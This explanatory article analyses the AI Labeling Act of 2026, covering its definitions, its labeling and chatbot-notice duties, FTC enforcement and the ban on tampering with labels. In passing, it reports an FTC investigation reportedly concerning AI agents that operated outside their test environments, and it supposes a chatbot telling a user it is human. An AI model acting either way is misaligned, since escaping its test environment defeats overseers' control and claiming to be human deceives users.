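# The AI Labeling Act of 2026: Senator Schatz's bill to label AI-generated content and chatbots

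## The bill and the problem it addresses

The AI Labeling Act of 2026 (S. 4915) is a U.S. Senate bill that would require labels on realistic images, video and audio made or altered by artificial intelligence (AI). It would also require chatbots to carry a notice identifying them as AI. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, sponsors the bill, with John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, as cosponsors. It has not become law, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that it has moved beyond committee.

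Schatz introduced the bill on June 24, 2026, according to the Senate's official record, *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The sponsors announced it a day later, and some reports, including Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), give June 25 as the date of introduction. Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026) and The Maui News' *Schatz introduces AI labeling bill* covered it in Hawaii in July.

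In August, PolicySoup's page *S. 4915 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no committee work on the bill, such as hearings, amendments or a vote to send it to the full Senate, and news coverage from September through November mentions none. Most bills never get that far. Schatz and Warner put their public effort that autumn into a different bill. Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that they joined Andy Kim of New Jersey in trying to force a vote on a federal AI safety board and on a rule that companies share new models with the government before release. A 2023 labeling bill failed to become law, and this one will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

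### What generative AI can fake, and what it costs

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a very large number of examples and then produces new pictures, video, sound or text, usually from a short written request. A user can ask for a photograph of an event that never took place, or supply a recording of someone's voice and get speech in that voice that the person never spoke. Scammers use such tools to produce social media profiles, cloned voices and identification documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

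The tools are also cheap enough for their output to flood a market. The music streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that it was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, some 44% of all new uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide. A synthetic song is not in itself a fraud, but listeners can no longer assume that a person made the music they are hearing.

The senators' joint announcement, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), begins with a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military. The image spread online in May 2023 and, by the senators' account, caused a dip in the stock market. They then cite fake images of Donald Trump under arrest, which millions of people saw on social media and which the senators present as an early sign of manipulation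 during elections. Their last example is scam calls in which fraudsters imitate a family member's voice.

Those two images date from 2023, and image generators have improved considerably since. The best official source for a current measure of harm is the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints linked to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. This was the first such count the bureau had published. The table below compares those complaints with the total.

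| FBI complaints, 2025 | AI-related | All |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | about $39,900 | $20,699 |

AI therefore figured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, and the average AI-related complaint involved nearly twice as much money as the average complaint overall. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that most of the AI-related money, $632 million, went to investment scams. These are the costliest category in the FBI's report with or without AI, so the higher average does not show that AI made the frauds more lucrative.

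The true figure could be much higher. iTnews reported that the FBI itself cautioned that its count may be too low. A victim who never realizes that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. Older people have the most at stake in fraud generally. AARP (2026), the advocacy organization for older Americans, cited the same FBI report as showing that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2025, about 60% more than the year before.

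The $893 million figure, though, overstates the losses that labels could prevent. The FBI's tag covers complaints with any connection to AI, including uses that the bill would not regulate, such as a chatbot that writes a scammer's messages. Some of those victims would presumably have lost their money to fraud even without AI. The figure is also of little use for measuring harm from false news pictures like the one of the Pentagon, because any damage falls on markets or elections and nobody files a complaint.

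In the cryptocurrency investment frauds that the FBI describes, the criminal makes contact through a text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a messaging service. A label on a fake video might put the target on guard at first contact on a large social network, but it would help less in private messages, where the persuasion and the payment usually happen.

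### What the bill means by its terms

The labeling duties apply to "covered AI-generated content." The U.S. Senate text defines this as an image, video or audio recording, or a combination of them, that a generative AI system has created or substantially modified. Content is covered only if the use of AI materially changes what a reasonable person would understand from it and a reasonable person would believe that it did not come from generative AI.

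The fake Pentagon photograph easily meets both conditions, since AI created the explosion and people believed the picture was real. A holiday photo that was only brightened with an AI tool does not meet them, because its meaning stays the same. A cloned voice on the telephone counts as audio, so the voice tool's maker would have to put a label in the sound itself. But a telephone line is not an online platform, so there is no social network to add a second warning.

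The condition concerns what people believe about how something was made, so "realistic", the usual shorthand for the content it covers, is slightly misleading. An AI-made watercolor or pop song could need a label if a reasonable person would credit it to a human artist, even though neither depicts a real event. If the public grows so used to synthetic media that a reasonable person suspects AI everywhere, less content will meet the definition, and the duty to label could shrink as fakes become more common. How far it shrinks would depend on how regulators and courts interpret the reasonable-person standard.

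The labeling duties do not cover written text. Schatz described the bill more broadly than it is worded in the announcement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, saying that "if any digital content is made by AI, it should be labeled." He also spoke of people's right to know whether the content they "see and read online" is "real or not," which Maui Now reported as "real or original." The label the bill requires would not settle whether content is real or original. It would tell a viewer that AI was used to make a picture, but that picture may still illustrate something true. A genuine photograph with a false caption would not need a label.

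The bill would require two kinds of disclosure for covered content. A visible label is a notice people can see or hear, such as text in the corner of a picture or a spoken sentence in a recording. A machine-readable disclosure is data, attached to a file or hidden inside it, that software can read but a viewer normally cannot. It would record that AI made or changed the content, which system and version did so, and the date and time, but it would not have to identify the user.

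The two are meant to work together. A company whose AI system produces a video would put both into the file. When someone posts the video on a large social network, the network's software would read the hidden data and display its own notice to viewers. The bill gives this role only to services with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue. It calls the party responsible for the AI system the "provider" but doesn't define the term, although much of the bill depends on it.

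Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. For a news photograph, that might include the date it was taken and each later edit. A machine-readable disclosure is one piece of provenance, but cameras and editing programs can also attach provenance records to genuine material.

The "liar's dividend" is what a bad actor gains by falsely calling genuine content AI-generated. A politician caught on tape can claim the recording is a deepfake, a convincing AI-made imitation of a real person, and that claim becomes more plausible as deepfakes improve. Labels could reduce this problem or make it worse. If nearly all synthetic audio carried a label, a recording without one would be harder to dismiss. But a false AI label on a genuine recording would seem to prove the politician's claim. The bill would have large platforms make a good-faith effort to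 address the problem and a group of experts advise on how to keep false AI labels off genuine content.

The bill defines a chatbot as a "generative artificial intelligence system" that converses by text, sound or image, including systems that post publicly on their own and those built into search engines. But it limits the quoted term to software that produces or modifies images, video or audio. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that can only write would not have to identify itself. This is almost certainly a drafting error, since the definition expressly mentions textual conversation, and Congress could fix it in a few words.

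Two federal agencies would put the law into practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce the labeling and chatbot duties. Fraud is already a large part of the FTC's work, and in 2025 it counted a record of about $16 billion in reported losses to fraud of all types. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards, would bring together companies, researchers, privacy experts and others within 90 days after the law is enacted. That group would then have a year to publish standards for labeling and detecting covered content.

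People disagree about whether the bill's requirements would work and whether the government may impose them. Labels may be lost before AI content reaches viewers, and viewers who do see them may not judge the content any better. It is also unclear whether telling people that they are talking to a chatbot would work. Compelled notices also raise a free-speech problem, which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited when she vetoed a different bill in November 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Other governments and some companies already label AI content, so it is debatable how much a federal law would add.

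## What AI companies, platforms and chatbot operators would have to do

Most of the bill's labeling duties fall on the companies that supply AI tools, and none fall on people who merely use them. Someone who orders a fake news photograph from an image generator and posts it online would not have to disclose where it came from, because the company behind the generator should already have put a label in the picture. (A separate ban on tampering with labels does apply to users.)

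### Labels, hidden data and detection tools

Under the U.S. Senate text, every provider of a system that produces covered content would have to put a "clear and conspicuous" label in the content itself. A caption on the web page where a picture first appears would not be enough. An image would need words or a symbol within it, and a recording would presumably need a spoken notice or a recognizable sound. The provider would also have to make the label accessible to people with disabilities, as far as is technically and economically feasible. For blind people, for example, the provider might need to add a description of an image's label that screen-reading software can speak aloud.

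A user may be able to remove an embedded label, for example by cropping it out of a picture. The bill's predecessor, the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023), required labels that later users could not easily remove, as far as technology allowed. The 2026 bill does not impose that duty on providers, but it has NIST's working group consider how to make labels "indelible, tamper-resistant, and tamper-evident."

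The provider must also "bind or embed" a machine-readable disclosure. It appears that either method is acceptable. Binding seems to include metadata, which is stored in the same file as the picture, and embedding seems to include a watermark, which is a signal within the image or sound itself. The bill uses an existing statute's definition of "machine-readable", which Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) reproduces. Under that definition, a computer must be able to process the data easily without human help or loss of meaning. The definition concerns the data's format, so metadata could satisfy it and still be lost when someone takes a screenshot.

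The record must include the system, its version, the time of creation and "any other relevant information." The working group would advise on what that last category includes. The record need not identify the user, but this clause doesn't forbid a provider from including the user's identity.

The bill is less clear about how precise the record must be when only part of a file is synthetic. If an editor inserts ten seconds of AI speech into a genuine hour-long interview, the record has to identify "the content that is covered AI-generated content," which could mean those ten seconds or the whole file. The visible label would only need to state that the recording includes AI-generated content.

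Reading the hidden data requires software, so the provider must make sure that users and covered platforms can detect its covered content and see the recorded details. If a widely available tool already works on the provider's output, the provider only has to give clear instructions for finding and using it. If no such tool exists, the provider must supply one. Access does not have to be free, but detection must not impose an "undue financial burden."

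The bill does not define "user," so a provider that opened its detector only to its own customers could argue that it had complied. That would defeat much of the purpose, because the person with the best reason to check a suspicious video is often someone who received it and has never had an account with the company whose software made it.

Providers must also help covered platforms meet their own obligations. The bill doesn't specify how, but useful help might include documenting the hidden data's format and warning platforms before it changes. This duty applies to any content that the system creates or substantially modifies, while the other three apply only to covered content.

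The provider duties contain only one exemption, for material that a provider makes solely for internal research and development and does not intend to release or use commercially. Customers' internal work is not exempt, so an advertising agency that generated realistic draft images only for its own staff would still receive labeled drafts. Satire, film and art are not exempt either. The FTC could create exceptions by regulation, and the bill lists very minor pieces of content as a possible one, but the agency would not have to create any.

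### Which content would need a label

The table applies the bill's two-part definition of covered content to five cases. The answers are interpretations of the text, since no regulator or court has ruled on what it means.

| Example | Did AI materially affect the meaning? | Would a reasonable person believe it was not AI-made? | Label required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic fake explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
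| Cartoon dragon | Yes | Perhaps, if it could pass for an illustrator's work | Uncertain |
| Phone photo brightened with AI | No | Yes | No |
| Cloned voice of a relative asking for money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-written article | Does not matter, because it is text | Does not matter | No |

A company could cite Section 7 of the bill as a reason to leave cartoons unlabeled, even though a polished cartoon could easily pass for human work. The section directs the working group to give the FTC examples of content that is "realistic enough" that a reasonable person "would not necessarily assume" AI made it, and a cartoon is not realistic in the ordinary sense.

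In another respect, the section 7 wording is broader than the definition in section 8. A viewer with no opinion about where a picture came from would not necessarily assume that AI made it, but would not actively believe that it was made without AI either. The two wordings will give different answers more often when more viewers are undecided. A court would probably start from the definition, because it governs the whole act.

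The brightened photo needs no label only because its meaning has not changed. The software that brightened it may well count as a "generative artificial intelligence system," even if it is nothing like an image generator. The bill takes its definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. That definition, reproduced in Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019), includes any system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets." Under the bill, any software that uses such AI to create or substantially modify images, video or audio is a generative system. Many camera and photo-editing apps could fit that description, so their makers would have to work out which edits need labels.

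The same editing tool can produce both kinds of result. Erasing a stranger from the background of a beach photo probably doesn't change its meaning, but erasing one of the people at a business meeting gives viewers a false idea of who was there, so that picture probably needs a label.

Cloned voices raise a similar difficulty. A person who can no longer speak may use a synthetic copy of their own voice, which listeners may take for natural speech. The bill has no exemption for people who consent to the copying. The maker of the voice tool could argue that AI has not changed the meaning, since the words and the apparent speaker are both genuine. In a scam call, however, AI changes who seems to be talking. Drawing the line there seems sensible, but the software cannot reliably distinguish between the two kinds of customer.

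The bill would not require a label on an AI-written article, even if readers believe a person wrote it. For text, the working group would only develop recommendations. If a synthetic voice reads the article aloud, the recording might need a label, because it is audio and listeners could take the narrator for a human. In the announcement from Sen. Mark Warner's office, Mary Rasenberger, head of the writers' organization the Authors Guild, welcomed the bill because AI is flooding the market with "synthetic books and articles." But the bill would not require labels on those works, except perhaps on their illustrations and audio editions.

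### Why a provider might label everything

When an AI generator makes a picture, usually only the user knows what it is for. The same image of an explosion could go into a film director's storyboard or onto a fake news account, and what it means to a viewer depends partly on the caption. A provider could try to sort its output automatically, perhaps with a second AI model that estimates whether people would think a person made each picture, but any such filter will make mistakes.

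Those mistakes would not be equally serious for a provider. Leaving a label off covered content breaks the law and risks penalties from the FTC, while putting an unnecessary label on an AI-made cartoon does not violate section 2. For a company that handles millions of requests a day, labeling everything is probably the cheapest and safest course. The downside would fall mostly on customers, who would get marks on pictures that did not legally need them.

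Blanket labeling makes much less sense for editing software. If a phone maker labeled every photograph that its camera had sharpened, a huge number of genuine pictures would carry AI labels, and anyone who wanted to dismiss one as fake could point to the label. The bill relies on the working group to limit this by giving examples of content that does not need a label and studying how to keep disclosures from overwhelming consumers. But the group would have a year to publish its guidance, and providers would have to decide what to label before then.

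### Who counts as a provider

Because the bill does not define "provider," it is sometimes unclear who must add the label. If one company trains an image model and a small firm builds a greeting-card app on top of it, both appear to be providers, since the app also uses AI to create images. Both might add a label, or each might assume the other had. A clause on safe harbors, which would protect companies that follow approved standards, refers to a person who "makes available" a generative system. That suggests the test is whether a business offers the system to others, but the labeling duties do not use the phrase.

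The bill also sets no minimum size for providers. A student who put an image tool online would have the same duties as Google, including helping large social networks comply.

The uncertainty extends to businesses outside the AI industry. Writing in the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *AI: The Washington Report*, Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) advised organizations that use generative AI for marketing, teaching or other public material to check whether their uses would trigger disclosure duties. A business that only buys pictures made with someone else's tool is probably not a provider, but one that has built its own tool on another company's model might be.

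The bill is hardest to apply to open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer generally cannot see what those copies produce, and a user with some technical skill may be able to delete the code that adds the labels. The bill has no exemption or specific rules for open models. The original developer would be responsible for output it cannot control if it remains the provider. If the person running the copy becomes the provider instead, a hobbyist might have to offer detection tools to the public.

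The bill defines "open-source" but uses the term only to describe who should sit on the working group, and the definition covers source code, not model weights. California's AI transparency law, by contrast, has a separate category for websites that offer a model's code or weights for download, according to the National Law Review.

### What large platforms would have to do

A covered online platform is a public-facing website or app that mainly lets users share content with one another or search for it. It must also have either reached 10 million monthly U.S. users at any point in the previous 12 months or had gross revenue of more than $1.5 billion in the last tax year. The bill does not specify that this revenue must be American. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to the platform's own revenue or its owner's total revenue. If the owner's total counts, a little-used forum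 run by a very large corporation would be covered.

California sets its threshold at two million users and expressly includes mass-messaging services, as the National Law Review noted. The federal bill does not mention messaging. A regulator might argue that an app for exchanging videos is a forum for "user-to-user sharing," but the app's owner could reply that private conversations are not a forum. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that the bill does not name music streaming services either. Spotify's listeners search a large catalog, but labels and distributors supply much of it. It is uncertain whether that makes Spotify a "content aggregation service," because the bill also leaves that term undefined.

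A covered platform's main duty would be to identify covered content clearly to viewers, but only when the content still carries a machine-readable disclosure. It would not have to search for AI content that lacks one. For example, if a generator adds a correct disclosure to a picture of a burning building and a user uploads the original file to a large social network, the network would have to flag it. If the user instead uploads a screenshot that lacks the machine-readable disclosure, the network would not have to flag it, even if its moderators strongly suspect AI. Viewers would then depend on the visible label, if it survived. The network would also not have to flag a picture from a tool that never added a machine-readable disclosure.

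This keeps the duty manageable, because platforms would read data already in the file instead of guessing which of their users' pictures are synthetic. But the people most determined to deceive are also the most likely to have removed that data.

If providers overlabeled content, platforms would too. A platform would have to flag only content that meets the definition, but it is even less able than the provider to judge whether a particular cartoon does. Its easiest option would be to flag every file that carries a record.

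Platforms would also have to leave the disclosures intact, including when content moves to another platform. This duty has no exception for accidental removal. If a social network's software discards metadata when it shrinks an uploaded picture, the network would have to change the software or find another way to keep the disclosure.

Platforms must let anyone who shares content show its provenance to other users, along with details they add themselves. A photojournalist might use this to state where and when she took a genuine picture. For AI content, the flag is compulsory, but the name of the system and the date could stay hidden unless the person posting chose to show them. Flags and provenance details must be accessible to people with disabilities as far as feasible.

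A platform would meet its duty to combat the liar's dividend by "implementing strategies recommended by the Commission," meaning the FTC. It would have nothing to implement until the FTC recommended strategies, and the bill sets no deadline for the agency to do so.

### The chatbot notice

The bill would require anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to users to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure that it is an AI chatbot. There is no size threshold, so the rule could cover a dentist's appointment bot as well as ChatGPT.

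Many other bills cover fewer chatbots. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a chart for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the definitions in state and federal proposals as of February. Some exclude customer-service tools or systems that can discuss only a narrow topic, and a Utah bill applies only to chatbots with at least a million monthly users. Schatz's bill, which came out four months later, most resembles a group of proposals in the chart that cover any system that uses AI to simulate conversation, with no exclusions.

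The bill does not specify when the notice must appear or how often. A line on the opening screen might be enough, or the FTC might expect the notice to stay in view. For a bot that posts on social media by itself, the notice could go on the account's profile or on every post.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), a bill mainly about children and AI companions, is more exact than the labeling bill. In the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026, a chatbot must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human being, and it must be programmed not to claim to be human. The labeling bill does not prohibit that claim, so a chatbot could carry the required notice and still tell a user who asked that it was a person. The FTC might well treat that as deception under its existing powers.

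The more serious problem is a drafting gap that could exclude text-only chatbots. On a literal reading, a chatbot must be a generative system, and a generative system must create or modify "digital content," which the bill limits to images, video and audio.

Some of the wording suggests that the chatbot definition also covers bots that only write. It refers to "textual" conversation and includes systems that post "digital content or text," and it would be strange to mention text twice in a definition meant to exclude those bots. Neither phrase settles the matter, though. The word "textual" still has a purpose if text-only bots are excluded, because a system that can draw pictures can also chat in writing. And the phrase "digital content or text" distinguishes text from digital content, which supports the literal reading that excludes them.

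The 2023 version defined a generative system as one that produced images, video, audio, multimedia "or text," which clearly covered ordinary chatbots. The 2026 bill drops the duty to label written text and also removes text from the definition. The drafters seem to have overlooked that the chatbot duty still depended on the definition including text.

The best-known assistants can generate images or speak, so they would have to carry the notice under either reading of the bill. The gap matters for simpler products, such as text-only customer-service bots, some companion apps and automated accounts that post written comments. Congress could close the gap by restoring "or text" to the definition of a generative system. This would not bring back the duty to label AI-written articles, because the definition of covered content would still include only images, video and audio.

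### What "clear and conspicuous" would require

Visible labels, platform flags and chatbot notices must all be "clear and conspicuous," but the 2026 bill does not explain the phrase. The 2023 version explained it, requiring, for instance, that a disclosure on a video with sound be visible, audible and impossible to avoid.

The FTC would probably turn to the guidance it already gives advertisers. Its *.com Disclosures* (2013) lists factors such as how prominent a notice is, whether it stays on screen long enough, whether a spoken notice is loud and slow enough, and whether the intended audience can understand the language. The agency's later guides on product endorsements, quoted in Public Citizen's *The FTC’s Unavoidable Clear and Conspicuous Standard*, use a shorter test. A disclosure must be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and on the internet it should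 be "unavoidable." The FTC explained that a notice fails this standard if people can miss it by not clicking a link.

By that measure, a chatbot operator could not put its notice in the terms of service, and a social network could not hide an AI flag behind a menu. But the FTC wrote this guidance for advertisements, which are mostly short and make a particular claim that the notice can be placed next to. It is little help with a two-hour film with one synthetic scene, or with a song. A spoken notice at the start of a song would be clear enough but would irritate many listeners, and anyone who heard only an excerpt would miss it.

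### The working group and the timetable

Many of these questions would go to the working group that NIST convenes. Its members would include AI developers, platforms, news publishers, privacy advocates, cryptographers, consumer psychologists and people who represent victims of AI-generated content. The bill does not set the number of seats or say how the group should settle disagreements, even though some members would be writing standards for their own industry. The 2023 version exempted its working group from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings. The new bill has no such exemption, so the public could probably follow the discussions.

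The group would write technical standards and advise the FTC on whether the law's requirements are feasible. It would also propose how accurate detection tools must be and decide which existing ones are good enough. The table shows the latest date for each step if every participant used all the time available.

| Step | Time allowed | Days after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| NIST sets up the working group | 90 days from enactment | 90 |
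| The group publishes its standards | 1 year from its creation | about 455 |
| The NIST director reports to Congress | 180 days from the standards | about 635 |
| The group disbands | 60 days from the report | about 695 |

The standards could therefore arrive 15 months after the bill became law, and the report, with recommendations for further legislation, could follow at 21 months. NIST or the FTC could reconvene the group later to consider new technology.

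The labeling duties would start much sooner, because the bill sets no effective date. The Tenth Circuit (1998), a federal appeals court, applied the Supreme Court's rule that a law takes effect on the day it is enacted unless Congress clearly directs otherwise. Providers would have to label covered content, platforms would have to flag it and chatbots would need their notices from the day the president signed the bill.

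Some companies could meet part of these requirements quickly, since adding a line of text to a chatbot's screen is not difficult. But the machine-readable disclosure has to conform to, or work with, standards "specified by the Commission and the Working Group," and those might not exist for the first 15 months. A provider could adopt an existing industry format and hope that the group later approved it. The FTC would be unlikely to punish a company for not following standards that had not been written, but the bill does not expressly protect companies in that position, and it does not give them more time if the group finishes late.

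Other legislators have given companies time to prepare. The GUARD Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and California delayed its own labeling duties from January to August 2026. The labeling bill's sponsors could do the same by starting the machine-readable duty some months after the standards come out. The visible labels and chatbot notices could start earlier because they depend much less on technical standards.

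## Penalties, enforcement and the ban on tampering with labels

The FTC would enforce section 2 of the AI Labeling Act, which contains the duties to label content and identify chatbots. Section 3 would prohibit tampering with labels, and the US attorney general, state officials and some AI companies and platforms could sue people who do so. An ordinary person deceived by a fake could not sue under either section.

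### What a company would risk by not labeling

The U.S. Senate text treats a breach of section 2 as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This lets the FTC seek a fine for a company's first violation. Without such a rule, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company first and can fine it only for disobeying that order.

The maximum fine is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The FTC raised it from $51,744 in January 2025. The maximum normally rises with inflation every year, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increases because a government shutdown had prevented the release of price data for October 2025. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) gives this reason for leaving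 that agency's own fines unchanged.

Actual fines could be much lower. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) describes the figure as the most the FTC can seek in litigation. The company must also have broken the rule knowingly, or the violation should have been obvious to it, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. A provider that wrongly decided a polished cartoon needed no label could probably defend itself on that ground, but this would be much harder for one that released a photorealistic image generator with no labels at all.

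The bill does not define what counts as one violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on how courts count. If every unlabeled image is a violation, 1,000 images could cost a provider up to $53.1 million, and a popular generator makes that many in minutes. But the FTC Act also has a rule that counts each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation. If courts applied that rule instead, a full year without labels would cost at most about $19.4 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford.

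The FTC could also ask a court to make the company compensate consumers injured by the violation. This is the most direct way victims could get money under the bill.

Some organizations would have duties that the FTC could not enforce. The bill gives the agency only its usual jurisdiction, which generally excludes banks and nonprofits. A bank's chatbot would need a notice, but the FTC could not penalize the bank for leaving it out.

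### Exceptions and safe harbors

The FTC could make exceptions to any requirement in section 2 after inviting public comment. It could also approve technical standards, and a company that followed them would count as complying with the section. This safe harbor would give companies some certainty about a law with many vague terms.

As written, the safe harbor is broad. A provider that followed an approved format for hidden data could argue that it no longer needed a visible label, because the bill treats such a provider as complying with the whole section. The FTC may approve only standards that "comply with the requirements of this section," so it should require visible labels too. But the agency would largely decide whether a standard met that test.

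The bill does not expressly authorize the FTC to define terms such as "provider" by regulation. The agency could publish guidance or use its general procedure for writing consumer protection rules, which is slow.

### Whether the FTC would use its powers

The FTC would take on this work with a reduced budget. Congress gave it $383.6 million for fiscal year 2026, about 10% less than the year before, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. That pays for 1,100 full-time posts, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. The agency has asked Congress to fund 1,183 posts in 2027, including 583 in consumer protection. It already has duties under more than 80 laws, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that it needed the extra money for expensive lawsuits and antitrust staff. Labeling would therefore have to compete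 with other priorities even if Congress granted the request.

The FTC filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court in fiscal year 2025 and won 14 judgments with civil penalties. The penalties totaled more than $1 billion, but one settlement with Amazon included a $1 billion penalty, so the other cases presumably brought in far less. With that caseload, the FTC would probably pursue a few major AI providers and leave most small apps alone.

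The AI cases that the FTC highlights from that year concern false advertising. Workado promoted a detector as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing, but it was 53% accurate in independent tests. Ascend Ecom allegedly promised customers thousands of dollars a month from online stores that ran on AI tools. The FTC did not accuse either company of hiding that its output was AI-generated.

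The case of Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, gives a better idea of how Ferguson might approach the bill. Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr in 2024, arguing that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in 2025, under Ferguson's leadership.

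The labeling bill would answer Ferguson's legal objection, because Congress would place the duty on the developer and the FTC would not have to prove that anyone was hurt. He might still object to the policy, since he said in September 2026 it was not the time for new AI laws. But he does not oppose all action against AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan also reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, reportedly over, among other things, AI agents that operated outside their test environments.

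The FTC's closest experience is with the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request. The FTC began enforcing that duty in May 2026, with the same maximum fine of $53,088, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) reported. The agency also planned a website where people could report platforms that failed to comply. A similar site would probably work less well for missing labels because, unlike the victim of a sexual deepfake, someone who sees a convincing unlabeled video may not realize that it is fake.

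Enforcement would also depend on the president. On June 29, 2026, five days after Schatz introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects the ruling to strengthen White House control over what the agency enforces. Only two of the FTC's five seats were filled in April. In November, Trump nominated another commissioner, FTC director Christopher Mufarrige, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*.

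The FTC has already followed the president's lead on AI. Within days of the ruling, it released a policy statement that closely tracks the administration's AI agenda (Branch, *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). An executive order had required the statement, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). In the statement, the agency proposed to pursue companies that steer their systems' answers toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones.

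A president who disliked labels could therefore have the FTC ignore violations or create broad exceptions. The bill gives state attorneys general no power to enforce section 2 in the FTC's place.

### What the tampering ban covers

Section 3 bans anyone, including ordinary users, from adding a label or other information about the origin of AI content that they know is false. The ban applies only if they intend to deceive someone or are substantially likely to. Giving a fake war photograph a record that attributes it to a journalist's camera would be a clear case.

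The section also bans knowingly distributing mislabeled material for financial benefit, whether it is AI content without its required label or genuine content with an AI label. For this ban, the bill does not require intent to deceive, so an advertising agency that cropped the label off a realistic AI picture and used it in a campaign would probably break the law. A film studio that removed the notice from a synthetic crowd scene could also break it.

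The bill would also bar anyone from deliberately making, importing or offering to the public a tool designed and promoted for defeating labels or for putting false AI labels on genuine material. The ban would cover free downloads, since the bill does not require a sale. Ordinary photo editors can crop out labels, but the ban would not cover them because their makers do not promote them for that purpose. For the same reason, it might not cover a label remover whose developer released it without promoting it.

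### Removing a label without making money

Read literally, section 3 leaves out an obvious kind of tampering, which is removing a label to deceive people without making money from it. Suppose someone generates a picture of an explosion, crops out the label, erases the hidden data and posts the picture to frighten people. None of the bans clearly applies, because this person added no false information, earned nothing from the post and offered no tool to anyone.

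This is an interpretation of the text, and a court might not adopt it. A caption such as "I took this from my office window" could count as false information about the picture's origin. "Financial benefit" might include advertising revenue from the account or a political consultant's salary. Scammers who profit from unlabeled fakes are clearly covered. The gap mainly helps pranksters, harassers and unpaid political activists.

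Section 3 would also do little to reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician who tells reporters that a genuine recording is AI-generated has not added a label. If an aide put a false AI label in the recording's file, the ban on false information would probably apply, though the aide could argue that a genuine recording has no "disclosure required under section 2" to falsify.

Copyright law handles removal differently, although the drafters clearly used it as a model. The relevant chapter, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains two bans that apply whether or not the violator makes money. Section 1201 bans breaking a digital lock that controls access to a work, such as a film or song, and dealing in tools for doing so. Section 1202 bans intentionally removing copyright information, such as the author's name, when the person knows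 or should know that this will help someone infringe copyright.

The labeling bill adapts the copyright rule on tools, often word for word, but has no general ban on removing labels. The sponsors may have left it out so that nobody would face a lawsuit for cropping a picture to fit a phone screen. They could protect innocent cropping just as well by banning removal only when the person intends to deceive.

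### Who could sue, and for how much

The US attorney general could sue anyone who violated section 3, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. An AI provider or large platform could sue anyone who used its system or service to break the tampering ban and harmed it by doing so. States and companies would have to notify the federal government, which could join their cases. While a federal suit was pending, states and companies could not start their own against the same defendant over the same violation.

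A fraud victim would have to rely on other laws to recover money, as would a photographer whose genuine picture circulated with a false AI label.

The attorney general could choose between damages of up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device or product and damages of up to $25,000 for each violation. A court could triple the award if the defendant broke the ban again within three years of a final judgment. The table shows the maximum amounts for someone who repeatedly removes labels and sells the results.

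| Case | At $2,500 per act | At $25,000 per violation | Higher amount, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 acts, counted as one violation | $10,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 1,000 acts, counted as one violation | $2.5 million | $25,000 | $7.5 million |
| 1,000 acts, each a separate violation | $2.5 million | $25 million | $75 million |

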